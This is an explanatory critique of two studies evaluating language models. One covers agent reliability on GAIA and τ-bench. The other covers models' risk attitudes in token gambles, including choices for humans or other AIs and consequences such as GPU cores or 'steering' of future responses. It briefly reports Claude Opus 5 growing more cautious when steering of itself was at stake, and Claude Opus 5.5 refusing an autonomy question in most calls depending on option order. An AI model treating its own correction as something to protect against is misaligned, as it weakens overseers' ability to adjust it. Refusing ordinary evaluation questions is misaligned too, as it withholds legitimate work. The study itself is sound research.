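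The nine models the study classes as non-reasoning ran at temperature zero, and the six reasoning models ran at their providers' defaults. Even at temperature zero, the agents' environments could vary between runs, because GAIA agents browse the live web, where pages change, and τ-bench's simulated customer may phrase its messages differently each time.

Outcome consistency, the (2p − 1)² measure, was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably score higher. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. But a weak model also gets a perfect consistency score on every task it always fails. The researchers use this to explain why some models became more consistent as GAIA's questions got harder.

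In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same research group recommends that evaluators also report how much results vary on each task. A developer can investigate an agent that always fails the same tasks, but it is much harder to prepare for one that fails different tasks each time.

The study also compared the agents' actions between runs. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs. The other is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. Agents scored much higher on the first, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign of unstable planning. Part of this gap arises because only the second measure depends on the order of the actions. Suppose the refund agent checks the policy, the order and the payment in one run, and the order, the payment and the policy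 in the next. The frequencies match, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three, so the second score is 0.33. A pair of runs can't score 1 on the second measure and less on the first, because identical sequences have identical frequencies.

Leaving out the 24 faulty airline tasks raised accuracy and made the agents' stated confidence a better guide to their success, but it did not reliably raise consistency. A wrong answer key that marks five successes as failures leaves outcome consistency at 1.

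The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe failures. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

### What the capped ratio hides

For each kind of change, Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio to baseline with a cap:

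robustness = min(accuracy after the change / baseline accuracy, 1).

The cap hides improvements. If an agent's accuracy rises from 40% to 80% when the airline renames its data fields, it scores 1, the same as an agent whose accuracy doesn't change. But the first agent's success depends heavily on the field names, which should make no difference.

The cap also biases the score downward for robust agents. If a change has no effect, chance still pushes measured accuracy above the baseline about half the time and below it the other half, and the cap removes only the upward errors. Suppose an agent's true accuracy on the 26 airline tasks is 60% in both conditions, with 130 runs in each and an average p(1 − p) of 0.1. The uncapped ratio would average about 1 and the capped ratio about 0.97, so a score slightly below 1 is compatible with perfect robustness.

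Even without the cap, changes on individual tasks could cancel out, because the ratio compares averages over all tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, the ratio is exactly 1.

### Paraphrases, faults and new formats

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each benchmark allows. An airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid tool calls to choose from, but a GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a different web search and drift further from the answer at each step.

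The paraphrases were not all equivalent to the originals. GPT-4o was told to keep all the information, but the filter described in the study removes only formatting debris and paraphrases shorter than ten characters. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A paraphrase begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris, which completes two steps of the reasoning for the agent. If paraphrases like these raised a model's overall accuracy, the model would score as perfectly robust because of the cap.

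In the fault test, each tool call had a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault, most often a time-out or a server error. Most models scored close to 1. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with genuine technical failures but not with rewording. Their published pseudocode suggests a simpler explanation, that most faults never reached the agents. When a fault occurs, the software that injects it makes up to three attempts to recover before the agent sees anything, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105, so a fault reaches the agent in only 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would have a 35% chance of encountering at least one fault, compared with 99% if every fault got through. If the experiment ran this code, the high scores are weak evidence that the agents themselves can recover.

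Most models also scored close to 1 when the format of the tools changed. For example, a departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM, and the field "flight_number" might become "flightNumber". Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these changes are mild compared with a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

### One gamble and eleven sure amounts

Mikaelson and colleagues ask a model to choose between a sure payment and a gamble that pays 20 tokens with probability 50% and nothing otherwise. The tokens are imaginary prizes, not pieces of text. The sure payment ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. The model makes each of these eleven choices 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 550 choices per version of the prompt.

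The *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. To estimate it, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the share of runs in which the model takes the sure payment:

probability of taking the sure payment = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x))),

where x is the sure amount on a standardised scale. The curve crosses 50% at x = −β₀/β₁, which they convert back into tokens. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates that the model avoids risk, and one above 10 that it seeks risk.

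A model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff, and takes the sure payment when the two are equal, would always gamble when the sure payment is 9 tokens or less and never when it is 10 or more. Its fitted curve would cross 50% halfway between, at 9.5, which is presumably why the study treats a value of about 9.5 as risk-neutral.

The robustness test is whether the certainty equivalent stays the same when parts of the prompt other than the sure payment change. The eleven payment amounts don't test robustness, because a sensible model should change its choice as the sure payment rises. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the answer format, the order of the options, and whether the model saw all eleven amounts together or one at a time. They also used 37 structural versions, which give the same information in a different layout or tone, such as legal jargon or the voice of a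 noir detective. Each structural version changes only one feature, so the test can't reveal interactions between these features. Another 31 semantic versions comprise the original prompt and 30 that add a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a warning that a financial adviser will review the answer.

### Reading the stability table

The study reports two kinds of spread, both in tokens. The first, "sampling stability", measures reliability. The researchers estimate it with a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates new choices from estimated probabilities instead of redrawing the recorded ones. For each sure amount, they move the observed share of sure choices slightly towards 50%, so that even unanimous results can vary. They then simulate 50 new choices per amount and refit the curve, and repeat this 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the resulting certainty equivalents is the standard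 error. They multiply it by the square root of the number of runs to get the spread for a single run.

The second kind, "perturbation stability", measures robustness as the largest difference between the certainty equivalents from any two versions of the prompt. For structural and semantic versions, the researchers first drop the most variable fifth.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
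|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural version | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic version | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presentation | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

A higher figure means a *less* stable model, despite the measure's name. In one sentence, the paper reverses this and calls Claude Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, although it is the least stable model on every measure.

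Chance can't explain Opus's sensitivity to wording. Assuming 50 runs, Opus's spread of 0.312 implies a standard error of 0.044 tokens for each certainty equivalent. Chance alone would then produce a range of about 0.18 tokens across 30 versions, but the observed range was 0.86.

The other three models may have responded to some changes despite the zeros. These models switch abruptly from the gamble to the sure payment, and the test offers only whole numbers of tokens. If a model's true switching point moved from 9.1 to 9.9, the model would still make the same eleven choices, and its estimated certainty equivalent would stay at 9.5. The zeros for structural and semantic versions also exclude the most variable fifth, which could include a few versions that changed the model's choices.

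Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the average payoff. Among full-size OpenAI models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, while both kinds of spread fell. Early models were also closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the amounts together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. If so, the stability comes from a rule that suits the task rather than from a settled attitude to risk.

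### Choosing for someone else

In the next experiment, nine models chose for themselves, for a human, or for another AI model. In the last two cases, they had to estimate what the other party would prefer. The table shows certainty equivalents for four of the models. The 95% *profile-likelihood intervals* contain every value that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject at the 5% level.

| Model | For a human | For itself | For another AI |
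|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.98 (7.86–8.11) | 9.10 (8.96–9.20) | 9.48 (9.01–9.63) |
| Kimi K3 | 7.76 (7.36–8.15) | 9.60 (9.39–9.81) | 9.18 (8.88–9.48) |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.34 (8.03–8.65) | 9.50 (9.35–9.65) | 9.58 (9.42–9.77) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.58 (9.44–9.99) | 10.44 (10.01–10.57) | 9.86 (9.74–10.03) |

GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.50 for all three beneficiaries. The interval runs from 9.02 to 9.98 because the model's choices show only that it would switch somewhere between 9 and 10. Five of the nine models treated beneficiaries differently, and all five were most cautious when the beneficiary was a human.

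To separate real differences from noise, Mikaelson and colleagues use the *Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test*. It compares the choices at each sure amount and then combines the results:

z = Σ(a_k − E_k) / √(ΣV_k).

Here a_k is the number of times the model takes sure amount k for one beneficiary, E_k is the number expected if the beneficiary makes no difference, and V_k is the variance of a_k under the same assumption. Suppose that at 9 tokens a model takes the sure payment in 45 of 50 runs for a human and 20 of 50 for itself. The expected number is 32.5 for each and the variance is about 5.7, so this amount alone gives a z of 12.5/2.4, or 5.2. Amounts at which the model always makes the same choice for both beneficiaries do not affect z.

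For the contrast between a human and the model itself, z was −9.79 for Kimi, −8.69 for Opus and −7.98 for GLM, far beyond what chance would produce. The researchers applied Holm's correction to each model's contrasts separately, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for each model. Across nine independent models, however, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 37%. Some of the marginal contrasts could therefore be false alarms, though the large ones are very unlikely to be.

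### Attaching consequences to the tokens

The researchers then told the models that the tokens would have a consequence for the beneficiary. A human would receive $10 per token. For an AI, the tokens would determine either extra GPU cores, which provide computing power, or stronger "steering" of its future responses towards helpful behaviour. In the next table, a negative shift means that the model became more cautious than it was for the same beneficiary without a consequence.

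| Model | Beneficiary | Consequence | Shift in tokens (95% bootstrap interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Itself | GPU cores | −0.51 (−0.78 to −0.24) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Itself | Steering | −1.06 (−1.32 to −0.80) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Another AI | GPU cores | −0.89 (−1.08 to −0.70) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Another AI | Steering | −1.18 (−1.40 to −0.96) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Human | Money | −0.10 (−0.36 to 0.18) |
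| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Human | Money | −0.67 (−0.92 to −0.44) |
| Kimi K3 | Human | Money | 0.39 (−0.02 to 0.79) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Any | Any | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.16) |

Of the 42 usable contrasts, 20 were significant after Holm's correction, and 18 of those were shifts towards caution. The type of consequence also mattered. When Opus chose for itself, consequences involving steering lowered its certainty equivalent by 0.55 tokens more than those involving GPU cores (interval 0.30 to 0.82).

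Kimi's shift for money and two smaller shifts in other models count as significant although their intervals include zero. This can happen because the test adds up differences in the choices themselves, while the interval is for the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

The certainty equivalent also requires a model to become steadily more likely to take the sure payment as the amount rises. Qwen3-8B had the largest apparent shift, −4.13 tokens, when it chose for another AI whose steering was at stake. The researchers excluded this result because the model's choices did not follow that pattern, so no single switching point describes them.

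Mikaelson and colleagues report no evidence that beneficiary and consequence interact, but their check can't detect an interaction. They compare the total shift, from a model's own tokens to a human's money, with the sum of two steps, one from the model's own tokens to a human's tokens and one from a human's tokens to a human's money. These steps add up to the total whatever the model does. Detecting an interaction would require a fourth condition, in which the model plays for its own money.

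All four cells exist for GPU cores. The GPU cores lowered Opus's certainty equivalent by 0.51 tokens when it chose for itself and by 0.89 when it chose for another AI, a difference of 0.38. If the two estimates are independent, the published intervals imply a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.71 for this difference, so Opus's response to the consequence probably did depend on the beneficiary.

### Stability at small stakes only

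GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost perfectly stable on the 20-token gamble, but both became more cautious as the stakes rose. The test of stakes used gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million, each with one outcome 50% below the average and one 50% above it. The models compared each gamble with 41 sure amounts, 50 times each, again at a temperature of 1.0.

| Model | Discount accepted to avoid the gamble, at $10 | At $10 million |
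|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

At the highest stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol was indifferent between a sure $9.2 million and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every level of stakes.

The earlier stability did not carry over to the stakes test because the earlier test only changed how the prompt described one small gamble. A model can treat every description of a 20-token gamble alike and still have a different policy for large sums of money. Difficulty with the arithmetic cannot explain the caution, because the prompt in the stakes test states the gamble's average payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure of the cause, but they suggest that the models may be imitating people, who also tend to become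 more cautious at high stakes, or that safety training makes the models careful when the consequences are serious.

A change in stakes is substantive, so greater caution is not necessarily a fault. An extra million dollars is worth less to someone who already has five million. But an investor who tests a model with $1,000 and then gives it her retirement savings can't assume that it will take the same risks.

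### Why the studies disagree about rewording

Temperature probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero where they could, which should make runs agree more, yet their agents were inconsistent. The models that chose between gambles gave repeatable answers at a temperature of 1.0. If a model has calculated that one option is better, that answer may score so much higher that sampling almost never picks the other.

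The tasks probably matter much more. A model can decide on the gamble with one multiplication and one comparison, while a GAIA agent must take a series of steps, each of which can go wrong. Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar contrast among more realistic choices. Changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, in three scenarios where the bad outcome was a lower quantity, such as less revenue. They moved it by only 0.01 to 0.06 in three matched scenarios where the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. The researchers suggest that choices are stable when the scenario makes one rule obviously right.

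The models also differ, since none of the four in the stability table is among the 15 agents. Several of those agents date from 2024, and older OpenAI models were also less stable on the gamble. An evaluator would have to run the same models on both kinds of task to separate the effect of the task from the effect of model age. Newer models are not always more stable, though. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one choice, about how much autonomy an AI should have, in 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure payment did. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis because it refused so often, and a certainty equivalent would not have captured this sensitivity to order.

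The two studies' paraphrases also tested different abilities. In one study, GPT-4o rewrote whole tasks and sometimes added or obscured information, while in the other, every version of the gamble prompt kept the same payoffs and probabilities. The agents may have lost accuracy partly because some rewritten tasks were harder to understand.

### What the error bars leave out

The error bars in Rabanser and colleagues' charts extend one standard error on either side of the score, so they contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide. If the bars reflect only variation between runs, they also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. For example, if success rates varied between airline tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, a claim about other airline requests based on 26 tasks would have a standard error of about 8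 percentage points, however many runs the evaluator added. The bars also don't cover how the results would change with another scaffold, since each benchmark used only one, or with paraphrases from a different writer.

The parametric bootstrap in the gamble study covers only chance variation between runs of the same prompt, not variation due to the choice of gamble or wording. The largest differences in the stability table have no intervals.

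Wording matters most for Opus. If its certainty equivalents across the structural versions follow a normal distribution, a range of 0.86 tokens corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2, so two random versions would typically differ by about 0.3. Its extra caution for a human, which Mikaelson and colleagues put at 1.10 tokens, is much larger than that. But much of the 0.51 shift when GPU cores were at stake could come from the wording of the sentence that introduced them. One of the semantic versions, which are supposed to make no difference, even tells the model that its tokens convert to compute credits. To separate the effect of the consequence from that of its wording, the evaluator would need several descriptions of the GPU cores and several irrelevant sentences of similar length for comparison.
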